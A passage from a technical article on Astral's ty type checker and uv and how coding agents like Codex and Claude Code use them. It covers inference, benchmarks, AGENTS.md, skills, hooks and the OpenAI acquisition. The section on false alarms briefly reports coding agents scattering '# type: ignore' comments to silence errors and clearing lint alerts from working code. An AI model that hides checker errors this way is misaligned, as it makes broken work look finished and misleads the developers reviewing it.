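ty treats a type as a set of values. `bool`, for instance, is the set of `True` and `False`. A union, written `int | str`, contains every value that belongs to at least one of the two types. An intersection, written `A & B`, contains only values that belong to both. Most Python programmers have seen unions, but the language has no standard way to write an intersection. ty uses them internally to keep track of what a program has already tested:

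```python
def to_number(quantity: int | str) -> int:
    if isinstance(quantity, str):
        return int(quantity)
    return quantity
```

Inside the `if`, ty intersects `int | str` with `str`, which leaves `str`. On the last line it removes `str` from the union, which leaves `int`, so the function is correct.

Other checkers also handle this example. Intersections are more useful when part of the type is unknown. Suppose an untyped package returns a value, and the shop's code tests whether it can loop over that value. Astral's *Type system* explains that ty gives the value the type `Unknown & Iterable`, which lets the code loop over it and use any other feature it might have. A checker that replaced the unknown type with plain `Iterable` would flag correct code that uses those other features.

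Unions can also include an unknown type. If a class sets `tracking = None` without an annotation, ty records the type as `Unknown | None`. This lets the program store a tracking number there later, but ty can still warn about code that doesn't handle `None`.

Marsh used a misspelled dictionary key to show what version 1.0 can infer. In his example, `Runner` describes a dictionary with a `name` and a time in `seconds`. A function takes a list of runners, adds one more and sorts them by time:

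```python
sorted(
    [*runners, {"name": "Ada", "seconds": 53.2}],
    key=lambda runner: runner["second"],
)
```

The last line should use the key `seconds`, not `second`, and Python would stop with an error when it tried to sort the list. To find the mistake before the code runs, ty has to infer the type of `runner`, which has no annotation. The existing entries are `Runner` dictionaries, so ty uses `Runner` as the expected type for Ada's entry. The entry fits, and ty infers that the whole list consists of `Runner` dictionaries. `sorted` passes each entry to the function on the last line, so `runner` must be a `Runner`, which has no key called `second`. ty reports the error and suggests `seconds`.

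If a checker treated Ada's entry as an ordinary dictionary, it would infer that each item in the list is either a runner or a dictionary. It might then reject the function even with the correct spelling, because the function's annotation allows only runners to be returned. Marsh tried eight checkers, and only ty both reported the misspelling and accepted the corrected function.

Another of Marsh's examples depends on an intersection. It combines two tests on a batch of values. One takes the batch's length, and the other loops over its whole numbers. ty infers that the input must be `Sized & Iterable[int]`, so it accepts a list and rejects an iterator, which supplies its values one at a time and has no length. mypy infers that no input is possible and rejects both. Marsh picked these examples to show ty at its best, and most Python code is simpler.

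### Rechecking only what an edit affects

When ty runs as a language server, it keeps its results in memory between edits. It relies on Salsa, a Rust library also used by the Rust language server rust-analyzer. rust-analyzer's *Durable Incrementality* (2023) explains that Salsa records which calculations used the results of others, so it can work out which ones to repeat when an input changes.

Suppose a model corrects the body of `postage_price` in the shop's 300-file program. The checkout code depends on the function's type, so if the function still returns a decimal number, ty can keep its earlier results for the checkout. If the model changes the function to return text, ty has to recheck every place that calls it. According to Astral's *Language server*, ty tracks these dependencies for individual definitions as well as whole files.

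When Astral released the ty beta in December 2025, it timed how long type checkers took to update their diagnostics after an edit to a central file in PyTorch. ty took 4.7 milliseconds, Microsoft's Pyright took 386 milliseconds, and Meta's Pyrefly took 2.38 seconds. For version 1.0, Marsh reports that ty was the fastest language server on 14 of 17 projects and on average 7.73 times as fast as Pyrefly. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because under *ty benchmark*, Astral's instructions for these tests, the program requests diagnostics from ty but waits for Pyright and Pyrefly to send theirs. In *Latest results*, a set of Microsoft timings that predates ty 1.0, Pyrefly was faster than ty at describing a value after an edit, taking 0.42 milliseconds to ty's 1.88.

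An agent that runs `uvx ty check` gets none of this benefit, because each command starts a new process and ty saves nothing on disk for the next one. To get it, the harness would have to keep a language server running and pass its diagnostics to the model. Marsh writes that Astral plans to use incremental checking outside the editor.

### Astral's figures for version 1.0

By the release on 1 December, ty was the default type checker at OpenAI, where it covered many millions of lines of Python. Marsh had hoped to test it on this kind of large codebase after the sale. Switching to ty brought a median 24-fold speedup and cut peak memory use by 73%.

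Marsh gives these figures without naming the checkers that ty replaced. They were probably older ones such as mypy or Pyright, because ty averaged only 1.46 times the speed of Pyrefly in Astral's own benchmarks. ty was the fastest checker on 16 of the 18 open-source projects in those benchmarks, but Pyrefly beat it on PyTorch.

Marsh also gives results for the typing conformance suite, a collection of test files that show where a checker should and shouldn't report an error. ty 1.0 produced 14 false positives (errors reported in correct code) and 13 false negatives (errors it missed). The beta had 224 and 405, and mypy has 190 and 109.

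Marsh calls the suite "an imperfect proxy" for how well a checker works on real code. It tests the written rules of Python's type system, but much of the difficulty in practice comes from missing annotations and from packages that do things the rules can't describe. A checker's developers can also work through the suite's failures one by one, which they can't do for code they have never seen. ty has improved on the suite since the beta, but that doesn't mean it will raise fewer false alarms than mypy on a particular project.

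### Timings from other people

Astral, which now belongs to OpenAI, made all of these measurements. Others have timed ty, but their tests are small or come from a competitor. エンジニアノート, a Japanese technical blog, generated 3,000 Python modules and gave each checker its own copy. *ty 1.0 vs. Pyrefly vs. Zuban vs. Pyright vs. mypy* (Aleinikov, 2026) used one annotated codebase of 17,999 lines. Both list the versions they tested. Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison* covers many well-known packages, but its ty figures predate version 1.0.

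| Code checked | Who measured | ty | Pyrefly | Pyright | mypy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant, December 2025 | Astral | 2.19 s | 5.32 s | 19.62 s | 45.66 s |
| Home Assistant, later versions | Pyrefly | 2.2 s | 2.2 s | 51.3 s | crashed |
| pandas | Pyrefly | 1.5 s | 1.9 s | 144.4 s | 13.9 s |
| NumPy | Pyrefly | 30.6 s | 4.8 s | 70.9 s | 8.0 s |
| OpenAI's Python package | Pyrefly | 4.6 s | 0.3 s | 3.9 s | 6.3 s |
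| 3,000 generated modules | エンジニアノート | 1.04 s | 1.26 s | – | – |
| 17,999 lines | Aleinikov | 0.042 s | – | 3.148 s | 1.015 s |

ty and Pyrefly are usually close, and both are usually far ahead of the older checkers. The exceptions are large, though. Before version 1.0, ty was slower than mypy on NumPy, and slower than Pyright on the package that OpenAI publishes for calling its own models.

Comparisons run without saved results also make mypy look slower than it often is in daily use, because mypy is the only checker in Astral's benchmark that can save results on disk and reuse them in the next run.

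### Why many projects use another checker

Pyrefly came out as an alpha in mid-2025 and reached version 1.0 in May 2026. In October, Google replaced its own checker, Pytype, with Pyrefly. InfoQ's *Google Adopts Pyrefly for Faster, More Accurate Python Type Checking* (2026) attributes the switch to speed, accuracy and lower infrastructure costs.

The developers of napari, a program for viewing scientific images, tried both ty and Pyrefly on their code and chose Pyrefly. According to Yadav (2026), in *From Any to Certainty*, they chose it for features that are practical for an old codebase. Pyrefly can read the previous checker's settings, silence all existing errors at once and later remove unneeded silencing comments. It can also write annotations automatically.

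An agent using Pyrefly's defaults could easily take a report of zero errors to mean the code has none. エンジニアノート ran ty and Pyrefly without a configuration file on code with known faults. ty found four errors, while Pyrefly used a cautious preset and reported zero.

mypy is still the most used. Its files had 198.7 million downloads from PyPI in October 2026, compared with 50.2 million for Pyright, 49.6 million for ty and 10.1 million for Pyrefly. Automated test servers account for an unknown share of these, and many people get Pyright through the editor VS Code instead. Astral's survey of the 25,000 most-downloaded packages is better evidence. Among projects that use a type checker, 11.6% use ty, which puts it third behind mypy and Pyright. Among those created in the past year, 22.6% use ty, 26.0% Pyright and 62.9% mypy, with some projects using more than one.

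Plugins are one reason to stay with mypy. Frameworks such as Django and SQLAlchemy create parts of their classes while the program runs, and a plugin can describe those parts to mypy. ty doesn't support plugins, and Astral has no plans to add them. Instead, ty has built-in support for Django, Pydantic, pytest and attrs, so a project that relies on a mypy plugin for another framework may lose checks by switching.

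### Type errors as feedback for a model

In Wiltz's survey, 24.4% of the 1,517 people who answered the question said an AI coding tool runs their type checker. The share who believe types make AI-written code more reliable rose from 18.5% in 2025 to 38.4%. But almost 30% were unsure how useful types are for AI-assisted coding, and Wiltz concludes that the question still needs empirical evidence.

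*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* provides some, from tests with older models. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, had six models write short Python programs that needed outside packages. They then asked another model, o3-mini, to repair the programs that failed, either on its own or with a checker's messages. These are the results for programs by GPT-4 on the three sets of tasks:

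| Repair method | DS-1000: runs / correct | Odex: runs / correct | BigCodeBench: runs / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% / 47.7% | 57.0% / 35.2% | 79.6% / 46.0% |
| o3-mini alone | 85.3% / 49.3% | 67.5% / 43.2% | 82.6% / 47.2% |
| o3-mini with mypy | 82.5% / 49.1% | 67.5% / 43.0% | 80.0% / 46.1% |
| o3-mini with Pyright | 82.1% / 48.7% | 68.1% / 43.2% | 80.4% / 46.1% |

o3-mini produced as many correct programs without the checkers' messages as with them, and slightly more on two of the three sets. It could not run the code and try again, as an agent can, so this is evidence only about whether type errors help with a single repair.

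An agent that runs its tests will find many type errors even without a type checker. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that agents run tests 8.8 times per task on average, and that `TypeError` and `AttributeError` (a call to something that doesn't exist) are among the most common failures. A type checker could report many of these earlier. But benchmarks that score an agent by running tests don't count the faults it finds on untested lines, such as the one in the mug shop's refund code.

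### Language servers as a way to search code

A language server can also help an agent navigate a project. For example, it can list every call to a function, whereas a text search such as grep also returns comments and unrelated functions with the same name. Researchers have tested this on whole agents, though they used Pyright instead of ty and didn't give the model any type errors.

*SWE-Master* (2026) tested models with and without a language server on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. With the server, MiniMax-M2.1 solved 70.4% of them, up from 68.4%, and GLM-4.7 solved 67.6%, up from 66.2%, both in slightly fewer steps. These gains, about ten and seven tasks, are small enough to be chance. The researchers then trained their own model to use the server. It solved 61.0%, compared with 61.4% before, and used 23.7% fewer input tokens, though they note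 that the extra training itself accounts for part of the saving.

Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, got less favourable results with three Claude models on Python and TypeScript code. To find the file that needed a fix, Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with the language server than with grep, and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, used fewer. Bug reports often name the function involved, so a text search finds it at once.

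When Opus had to list every call to a function in a Python project, all the calls it listed using the language server were real, compared with 76% using grep. With either tool, it found only about two thirds of the calls because it stopped looking too soon. The language server helped more when function names were common. It made a large difference on a TypeScript project with names such as `html` and `stream`, but none on another with distinctive names.

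When renaming functions across several files, Opus completed every rename with grep, 67% with a language server that returned only line numbers, and 83% when the server also returned the text of each line. The server missed a mention of the old name in a comment, which Xu counted as a failure although it would not have broken the program.

Xu also had to work around incomplete results from Pyright that an agent might not notice. Pyright at first found only 1 of a function's 14 references because it had not yet read the other files. A model that relied on that list would have left the other 13 unchanged.

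The study used six tasks or fewer for most comparisons, so the percentages are rough. It does show that access to a language server doesn't ensure that a model will use it. When Opus could choose freely between the two tools, it never used the language server to find a file, but used it for about half of its searches when asked to list calls.

### What passes unreported

ty can miss an error in fully annotated code when a value's type is unknown. Suppose the shop receives orders from a website as JSON. Python's function for reading JSON has the return type `Any` because the data could be anything, so every value the program takes from the order has an unknown type too. ty therefore accepts `line_total(order["quantity"], 5)`, even though `line_total` has full annotations. If the website sends "3" as text, the customer gets a bill for 33333. To prevent this, the program has to check or convert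 the data where it comes in.

Packages are a larger source of unknown types. In Wiltz's survey, 65.1% of respondents named missing type information in other people's packages as a difficulty, more than any other problem. Even an annotated package may not describe its requirements in enough detail. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe a NumPy function that accepts only a one-dimensional array. Its annotations don't include the number of dimensions, so neither mypy nor Pyright reported an error when a model passed it a list of pairs. The researchers also examined 600 calls to functions or options that models had invented or misused, and judged that static checks could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the set of tasks.

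A gap in the typing rules kept ty from catching the error behind the €665 bill for three mugs. A project can close it with `JustFloat`, a type in Astral's extra package `ty-extensions` that excludes whole numbers. If the shop's postage function had `JustFloat` as its return type, ty would report the undivided 650. Other type checkers may reject the annotation.

### What false alarms cost an agent

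Suppose the shop has a function that takes a `list[Item]` and adds up the value of its stock. An agent passes it a `list[Mug]`, and a mug is a kind of item. ty reports an error because a function with that annotation could add a teapot to the list, which would then no longer contain only mugs. This function only reads the list, so the program would work. The best fix is to change the annotation to `Sequence[Item]`, which is for sequences that the function reads but doesn't change.

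A strong model may allow for this. One that doesn't can use several calls trying to fix code that was already correct, or break it, as Deng and colleagues saw when models cleared lint alerts from working programs. It can also add the comment `# type: ignore`, which hides the error on that line and may later hide a real one there. Another of Wiltz's respondents complained of "lazy coding agents" that put these comments everywhere. Yadav warns of the same shortcut when a project changes checkers, since somebody still has to find out whether each error is a bug, a bad annotation or a mistake by the checker.

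A type checker can raise more false alarms than correct warnings. On BigCodeBench, 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged were faulty, and it flagged 20% of the faulty ones. On DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, the figures were 50% and 62%. The researchers had generated some of the type information automatically, so Pyright should do better on a project with well-annotated packages.

ty avoids some false alarms by working out which code can run. If a program has separate branches for two versions of Pydantic, ty checks only the branch for the installed version. Its messages can also point to the cause of an error in another file. When a project's settings allow a version of Python without `tomllib`, for example, ty shows the setting next to the failed import, so the model has less reason to rewrite the import itself.

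In the wrong environment, ty can report a page of errors, one for each package it can't find. *Bringing uv and ty together* (Sklenka, 2026) introduced the experimental command `uv check` in October, which should make this less common by combining the two tools. In an old project, the harness can record the existing errors before the agent starts and show the model only new ones. Reviewers can search the diff for added `ignore` comments and ask for a reason for each.

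## How Codex comes to run these tools, and whether rival agents can do the same

A coding agent can use ty only if it is installed on the agent's machine or the agent can download it. Something must also prompt the model to run ty, unless the harness runs the check automatically. OpenAI's documentation describes several ways to arrange this for Codex, and most of them exist for rival agents too.

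### What is on the machine at the start

Codex Cloud runs each task in a container, an isolated Linux system that starts from a saved image of installed software. OpenAI's image is called codex-universal. In May, Vaughan (2026) listed its Python tools in *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration*. The list includes uv and Ruff but not ty, along with older tools such as Poetry, Black, mypy and Pyright.

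A project can add ty with a setup script, which runs before the model starts work. The script can use the internet, but by default the agent can't. If the mug shop lists ty among the packages its developers need, the command `uv sync --locked` in the script installs it along with the others, and the agent can later run `uv run ty check` without a connection. If the shop leaves ty out and the agent tries `uvx ty check`, the command fails because uv can't download ty.

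The same happens if the model decides halfway through a task that it needs a new package. Matter's experiments showed how badly an agent can react when it can't get a package, so the shop may prefer to allow access to PyPI.

The image is public, and *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends running the setup script in a local copy first to catch a missing system package or a broken install command before it wastes a cloud task.

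On a laptop, Codex uses whatever tools the owner has installed. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the local sandbox typically lets commands write only to the current project's folder, and it too blocks network access by default. uv normally keeps its shared cache outside the project, so the owner may have to approve the first `uv run` or give Codex permission to write to the cache.

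Other companies set up their agents in much the same way. Google's *Environment setup* shows uv and Ruff already installed on the machines used by Jules, Google's cloud coding agent. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a setup script for Claude Code that also runs before the agent starts.

### Naming the tool in AGENTS.md

OpenAI defines AGENTS.md as a file of persistent instructions for Codex. It works in the app, the command-line program, the editor extension and the cloud, so the mug shop needs only one:

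```markdown
- Add packages with `uv add`, never with `uv pip install`.
- Before you finish, run `uv run ruff check` and `uv run ty check`.
- The tests never contact the carrier. Run them without asking.
```

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether such files help. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written one. Four models attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini ran in Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, and a small Qwen model in Qwen Code. The researchers also tested generated files on 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects that had no such file.

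The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. The generated files lowered it by 2% on the same projects and by 0.5% on SWE-bench. All three changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. But the developers' files beat the generated ones by a margin that chance would produce only about 4% of the time.

Generated files also raised the agents' costs by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the other tasks. The developers' files raised GPT-5.2's average cost per task in Codex from $0.38 to $0.54.

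The agents did respond to the files. When they had one, they ran more tests and read more files. They used uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap must come from the projects themselves, since a file usually mentions uv because the project uses it. But the gap is very large, and it fits Willison's suspicion that telling an agent when to run a tool may work as well as building the tool in.

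The results are less clear on the value of uv. The researchers had prepared a working environment before each task, so uv's main job was already done. They scored a change only by whether its tests passed, so an agent got no credit for recording a new package properly or following the project's style. A project may want an AGENTS.md file for those things. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere. Descriptions of the project's folders, which many of the files contained, didn't help the agents find the right code faster.

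*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a separate study in which Codex agents used less time and fewer tokens with an AGENTS.md file, though that study didn't test different ways of giving the agents the information.

All the models in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* are now old, and some instructions they needed are now unhelpful. Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, explains that earlier models had to be told to run tests, but GPT-6 Astra does so anyway, so the old instruction can cause needless testing. He suggests using AGENTS.md to give permission instead, for example by stating that the local tests are safe to run, as the last line of the mug shop's file does.

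### Skills and plugins

A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work that Codex can load when a task calls for it. Until then, only the skill's name and a short description are in the context window, so a long guide to uv takes up little space. A plugin is a package that can contain several skills and connections to outside services. Many of these connections use MCP, a shared standard for giving agents access to tools and data. Anyone can publish a collection of plugins, and OpenAI provides a command for adding it to Codex from a code repository.

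Astral publishes separate skills for uv, Ruff and ty. The uv skill covers projects, single-file scripts and moving from older tools. It directs the model to use `uv run` instead of calling Python directly, and to leave alone any projects that use Poetry or PDM. The installer adds the skill for every agent it finds on the computer, including Claude Code.

Few people seem to have installed these skills. A public listing shows 5,300 installations for uv and 3,700 for Ruff. A rival guide from the security company Trail of Bits, which also recommends Astral's tools, has 9,700.

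Claude Code users can also get guidance on all three tools from one official Astral plugin, according to its entry in Vibe Index's *claude code plugins*.

Publishers have had a common package format since August. *Agent Plugins 1.0* (Vaughan, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, VS Code and Amazon's Kiro as the first products to support it. Claude Code still needs its own description file, according to the documentation of Apache Magpie, an open-source project that supports several agents. Writing that file takes little extra work, and Astral has already done it.

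A skill's weakness is that the model has to decide to load it. Astral's *claude code plugins* warns that Claude sometimes needs prompting, and recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's equivalent of AGENTS.md. According to Provencher, if a user installs too many skills, Codex shortens their descriptions to make them fit, which leaves the model with less information for choosing between them. So a project with a skill for uv may still need the line that names uv.

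### Checks that start without the model

A hook is a command that the harness runs when a certain event occurs, such as an edit or a commit, so it doesn't depend on the model to run it. AI Playbook, an unofficial guide, gives an example of a Codex hook that runs a JavaScript project's linter and tests whenever the model tries to commit a change. The mug shop could use the same event to run `uv run ruff check && uv run pytest`.

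In its instructions for plugin authors, OpenAI allows hooks only in plugins that users install by hand in the desktop app. Astral therefore can't use an ordinary plugin listing to turn on a Ruff check for everyone who installs the plugin. The common plugin format doesn't help either, because it leaves hooks and language servers to each vendor.

Claude Code already has a closer connection to ty than Codex does. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install the Astral plugins for Claude Code* explains that Astral's plugin includes a ty language server, which adds type errors to the conversation as the agent works. This lets the agent benefit from ty's fast rechecking. OpenAI's list of what a Codex plugin can contain doesn't include language servers. Someone could connect ty to Codex through MCP, but they would have to write or find a program to link the two.

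### Habits from training

A model can also learn to use a tool in training. If a company has its model attempt thousands of Python tasks on machines with uv installed, and rewards the attempts that succeed, the model may learn to use `uv run` without being told to. Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies already train models on the tools in their own harnesses, and that doing so can substantially improve the models' coding.

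The tested models apparently hadn't learned to prefer uv, since they rarely used it unless a file named it. Newer models may have learned to. GPT-6 Astra runs tests without being prompted, which shows that a habit can move from a project's instructions into the model within a year. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trains its models with uv, Ruff or ty, and users and rivals can't tell how much any such training has helped.

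### What `uv check` does

The clearest new product of the Astral team's work on combining its tools is `uv check`, which Sklenka introduced on 13 October as an experiment. One command now does the following:

1. uv finds the project and prepares its environment, installing any missing packages.
2. It selects the version of ty recorded in the lockfile, and downloads the program if this is the first time anyone has used the command on that machine.
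3. It passes ty a structured description of the project's packages, dependencies and Python environment.
4. ty checks the code and prints its diagnostics.

`uvx ty check` can skip the first two steps, so an agent may get false import errors or run a different version of ty from the rest of the team. In a project that lists ty as a dependency, an agent could already avoid most of these problems with `uv run ty check`, so the main benefit of `uv check` is that the agent doesn't need to know to do that.

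The shop's `colours.py` script needs openpyxl, which isn't in the shop's environment, so an ordinary type check would report a missing package. With `uv check --script colours.py`, uv builds the script's separate environment and ty checks the file against that. In a repository with several packages, `uv check --all-packages` checks them all.

Although ty never runs the code it checks, installing a package can run code written by the package's maker. Astral has therefore left automatic installation for scripts off in editors for now. An agent that uses `uv check` to inspect an unfamiliar project should do so in a sandbox.

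In Codex Cloud, the setup script should also call the command once while it still has a connection, so that the ty download doesn't fail later. The machine needs uv 0.12.3 or newer. The list for Google's Jules shows uv 0.7.13, which would have to be upgraded first.

Astral plans to add Ruff, so that one command reports the misspelled `totl` and the quantity that arrives as text. It is also working on checks that need both uv and ty. uv reads the packages listed in the project file, and ty can identify the ones the code imports. `uv check` could compare the two lists and report a package that the shop no longer uses. The same comparison could in principle catch the import of `qrcode`, which the agent hadn't added to the project, though Sklenka mentions only unused packages.

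Nothing in the announcement is specific to Codex. Astral's uv skill already includes `uv check --script`, and Claude Code users can install that skill too.

### No integration for Codex alone

By early December 2026, about seven months after Astral's team arrived, OpenAI had not announced any integration of uv, Ruff or ty that works only in Codex. Marsh didn't mention one when he announced ty 1.0 and recommended it to all users.

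The tools available in one session give the same impression. *Codex Tool Reference* (Willison, 2026) lists all 232 that Willison had on 31 August, including 89 for GitHub, 21 for Gmail and 11 for pets. None of the categories was for Astral's tools. The session was of the kind OpenAI offers for office work, and the model could still have run uv as a command, but a special connection to uv would probably have appeared in the list.

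| Route to the tool | Codex | Rival agents |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in advance | uv and Ruff in the cloud image; ty not listed in May | uv and Ruff in Google's Jules |
| Setup script | Yes | Yes, in Claude Code and Jules |
| Instruction file | AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md in Jules and Qwen Code, CLAUDE.md in Claude Code |
| Astral's skills | Yes | Yes, including Claude Code |
| Hooks | Yes, with limits on plugins | Yes, in Claude Code |
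| ty language server in a plugin | Not in OpenAI's documentation | Yes, in Claude Code |
| Training with the tools | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

So far, an outsider who wanted the closest public connection between a coding agent and ty would choose Claude Code.

### Where an advantage could come from

Because the tools are free to use and change, and run from the command line, OpenAI can't gain much just by having Codex run them. Any advantage would have to come from something rivals can't copy from a public repository.

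OpenAI could, for example, train a model with ty running after every edit until the model became good at using ty's messages. Anthropic could do the same with the same version of ty. But OpenAI can also ask Astral's engineers for changes that suit training, such as shorter messages, and use them before anyone else. That might give it a lead of weeks or months, or longer if it kept the changes private.

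Joint design, the possibility that interested Marsh most, has a similar limit. Suppose Astral and the Codex team find that models fix code better when ty reports only the errors caused by the latest edit. If they add this feature to the public version of ty, Anthropic can use it in Claude Code. OpenAI's remaining advantage is its knowledge of how its own models behave and its freedom to change the model, the harness and the checker together. Neither company has published results showing how much this helps.

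The only gain supported by figures, such as the median 24-fold speedup when OpenAI switched to ty, is in OpenAI's own productivity. But any company can switch to ty, and an Anthropic programmer with a slow type checker might see a similar improvement.

A competitor can't get the Astral team's time. On Talk Python, Marsh explained that running ty on OpenAI's code would help the team decide which problems to fix before the stable release. He argued that this would benefit everyone, because a checker that handles OpenAI's code will probably handle other people's. That is plausible, but a fault that never appears in OpenAI's code may take longer to get fixed.

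### Control over uv, and the right to fork it

uv had more than 126 million downloads in the month before the announcement, by Willison's count. Python programmers had worried for years about leaving such an important tool to one investor-backed company, and the sale changed the worry more than it ended it. Willison's bad scenario was that OpenAI might use uv as leverage against Anthropic. He also knew from experience that a company can buy a product and its team, then later keep only the team.

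OpenAI can't easily stop Claude Code from running uv, because the licences let everyone keep using the versions already published. A gradual change is more likely. Astral could fix Codex's problems first, reserve some features for Codex, or give the public tools less attention each year, and people outside the company wouldn't know exactly when this had begun.

Astral's answer is that its users could leave. Douglas Creager, an Astral engineer, acknowledged that nobody can guarantee what the company will want years from now, but argued that under the licences the worst case is "fork and move on", meaning that other people would develop a separate copy of the project. Armin Ronacher, whose tool Rye became part of uv, had already called the code "very forkable and maintainable" in 2024.

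In a discussion on Python's official forum about Willison's post, one participant tried to count the people who might maintain a fork of uv. GitHub listed 536 contributors, but only 57 accounts had made five or more commits. Excluding bots, the Claude account and known members of Astral left 45 people, most of whom presumably have other jobs. Others pointed to OpenTofu, a successful fork of the infrastructure tool Terraform by volunteers and companies.

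Agents make a fork easier to write, but someone would still have to find people to maintain it. Marsh said on Talk Python that anyone can now produce a plausible change to uv with almost no effort, while a maintainer still needs about an hour to understand it. The new maintainers would also have to take over the prebuilt copies of Python that uv downloads. Marsh wants to move as many of Astral's changes as possible into Python itself, which would leave them less to take over.

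Another forum participant argued that if forking were a real option, OpenAI would have done it instead of paying for Astral. But OpenAI also wanted Astral's staff. The main difficulty with forking is that the people who know uv best now work for OpenAI. A fork is a believable defence against a sudden hostile act, such as a restrictive licence. It is a weaker defence against gradual neglect, because 45 busy people may never decide that things have become bad enough to fork.

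Marsh didn't expect promises to settle the matter and asked people to judge the team by what it does. He had checked the release rate and found it roughly constant before the deal, while it was pending and afterwards. But his check covered only about a month at OpenAI, and a release count doesn't show what the releases contain. The record since then is better evidence. Marsh said in June that ty would have a stable release by the end of the year, and it did. Astral updated its uv skill in August, well after the team had moved, and the installer still supports Claude Code. None of this looks like leverage against Anthropic, although seven months is a short time to detect a slow change of priorities.

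### The end of pyx and the release of its GPU packages

pyx was supposed to make Astral independent. Astral's *introducing pyx* described it in 2025 as the first part of a "Python cloud", a set of paid services that would extend the free tools. Besides storing private packages, it let companies block public ones that were too new or had known vulnerabilities. Astral also offered ready-made builds of PyTorch and other GPU packages that suited each customer's hardware.

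Astral no longer needs the income from pyx, its hosted package registry, and is closing it. By September, Cloudsmith's *pyx Registry Alternative for uv & Python* was advertising to pyx customers. They can keep using uv, which works with other companies' registries, but because of the sale they have to move their packages.

Marsh promised on Talk Python to open-source the work on GPU packages and make the packages free. Astral has largely kept that promise. By August, it had a public site with prebuilt packages for eight versions of CUDA, from 11.8 to 13.2, and it describes the build process as open source. The packages include FlashAttention, which speeds up AI models, and DeepSpeed, which helps train them. For CUDA 12.6 alone, the site has builds of FlashAttention for seven versions of PyTorch. An agent that finds the right build doesn't have to compile the package, which requires Nvidia's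 development tools and can easily fail.

The packages work with pip as well as uv, and any agent that can reach the site can use them. But users have to choose the build themselves, so an agent acting for them must check which CUDA and PyTorch versions the machine has, then install a matching build with uv, such as `flash-attn==2.8.3.post1+cu.12.6.torch.2.12`.

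## How much speed and repeatable results help an agent

The median 24-fold speedup that Marsh reported from OpenAI's switch to ty applies only to type checking. An agent also waits for the model and the tests, so a faster checker speeds up the whole task by much less.

### A simple model of task time

A rough formula for the length of a task is:

task time = number of loops × (model time + check time + test time)

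One loop is a reply from the model, a run of the type checker and a run of the tests. Suppose an agent needs 40 loops with 15 seconds of model time each, and a new checker takes 1 second where the old one took 24. These figures are invented:

| Situation | Old checker | New checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 1,560 s | 640 s | 2.4 times |
| 60 s of tests in every loop | 3,960 s | 3,040 s | 1.3 times |
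| No tests, a check in every tenth loop | 696 s | 604 s | 1.15 times |

If the agent checks in every loop, it saves 920 seconds with or without tests, but the tests make that a smaller share of the total time. So a fast checker helps most when the agent runs it often and the tests are short. Even a checker that took no time would only raise the gain in the top row from 2.4 to 2.6.

Faster tools also make a bigger difference when the model itself is faster. If each reply took 5 seconds instead of 15, the task without tests would run 4.8 times as fast with the new checker as with the old one.

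### Where agents spend their time

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Tools took about 60% of the time between a request and the final answer, and the model took the rest. Speeding up the typical tool call would save little time, because the median call took only 0.3 seconds and the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time.

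In Codex, calls under 10 seconds made up 88% of calls and 12% of tool time. If tools took 60% of the response time there too, making all of these calls instant would have cut response time by about 7%. A project whose type check takes 24 seconds has much more to gain from ty than one whose check takes three seconds. For checks shorter than three seconds, Codex's own overhead starts to matter. Starting the shell, getting approval and passing on the output added a median of 0.13 seconds and a mean of 1.11 seconds to each command.

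The developers were researchers who build and evaluate computer systems, so they may have run more long jobs than most programmers. Their agents also spent 92% of total session time waiting for the user, or 64% if each pause is capped at an hour.

Benchmarks show something different. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 runs of Claude Code on real software tasks. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on five benchmarks, using open models on their own GPUs.

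| Measured by | Work | Model | Tools | Starting the container and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday use | 41% | 60% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Software tasks | 40–45% | 13–24% | 31–48% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks | 71–98% | 2–29% | – |

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the shell commands by purpose. Tests took 73% of command time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. Package installation took about 10% with both, or 1% to 2% of the whole task. uv could have saved very little time, presumably because the ready-made container images already held most of the packages. Installation would take a much larger share on a bare machine.

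### Running the cheap checks first

An agent can also save time by skipping slow steps when a quick one has already failed. *CodeReel* (Shen and Lu, 2026) studied agents that make explainer films by writing programs. In the median Claude Code session, builds took 37% of the time. A typical build lasted 25.5 seconds, compared with 8 seconds of model time before each call. About half of the builds stopped at a check, for example because a caption was out of sync, and produced no film.

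CodeReel gives the checks priority and reuses frames from earlier versions. In trials with real agents, it cut the median wait for a build by 38% in Claude Code and 33% in Codex, compared with an ordinary pipeline that Shen and Lu had already tuned for speed. By the formula, a 38% cut in something that takes 37% of a session would shorten the session by about 14%.

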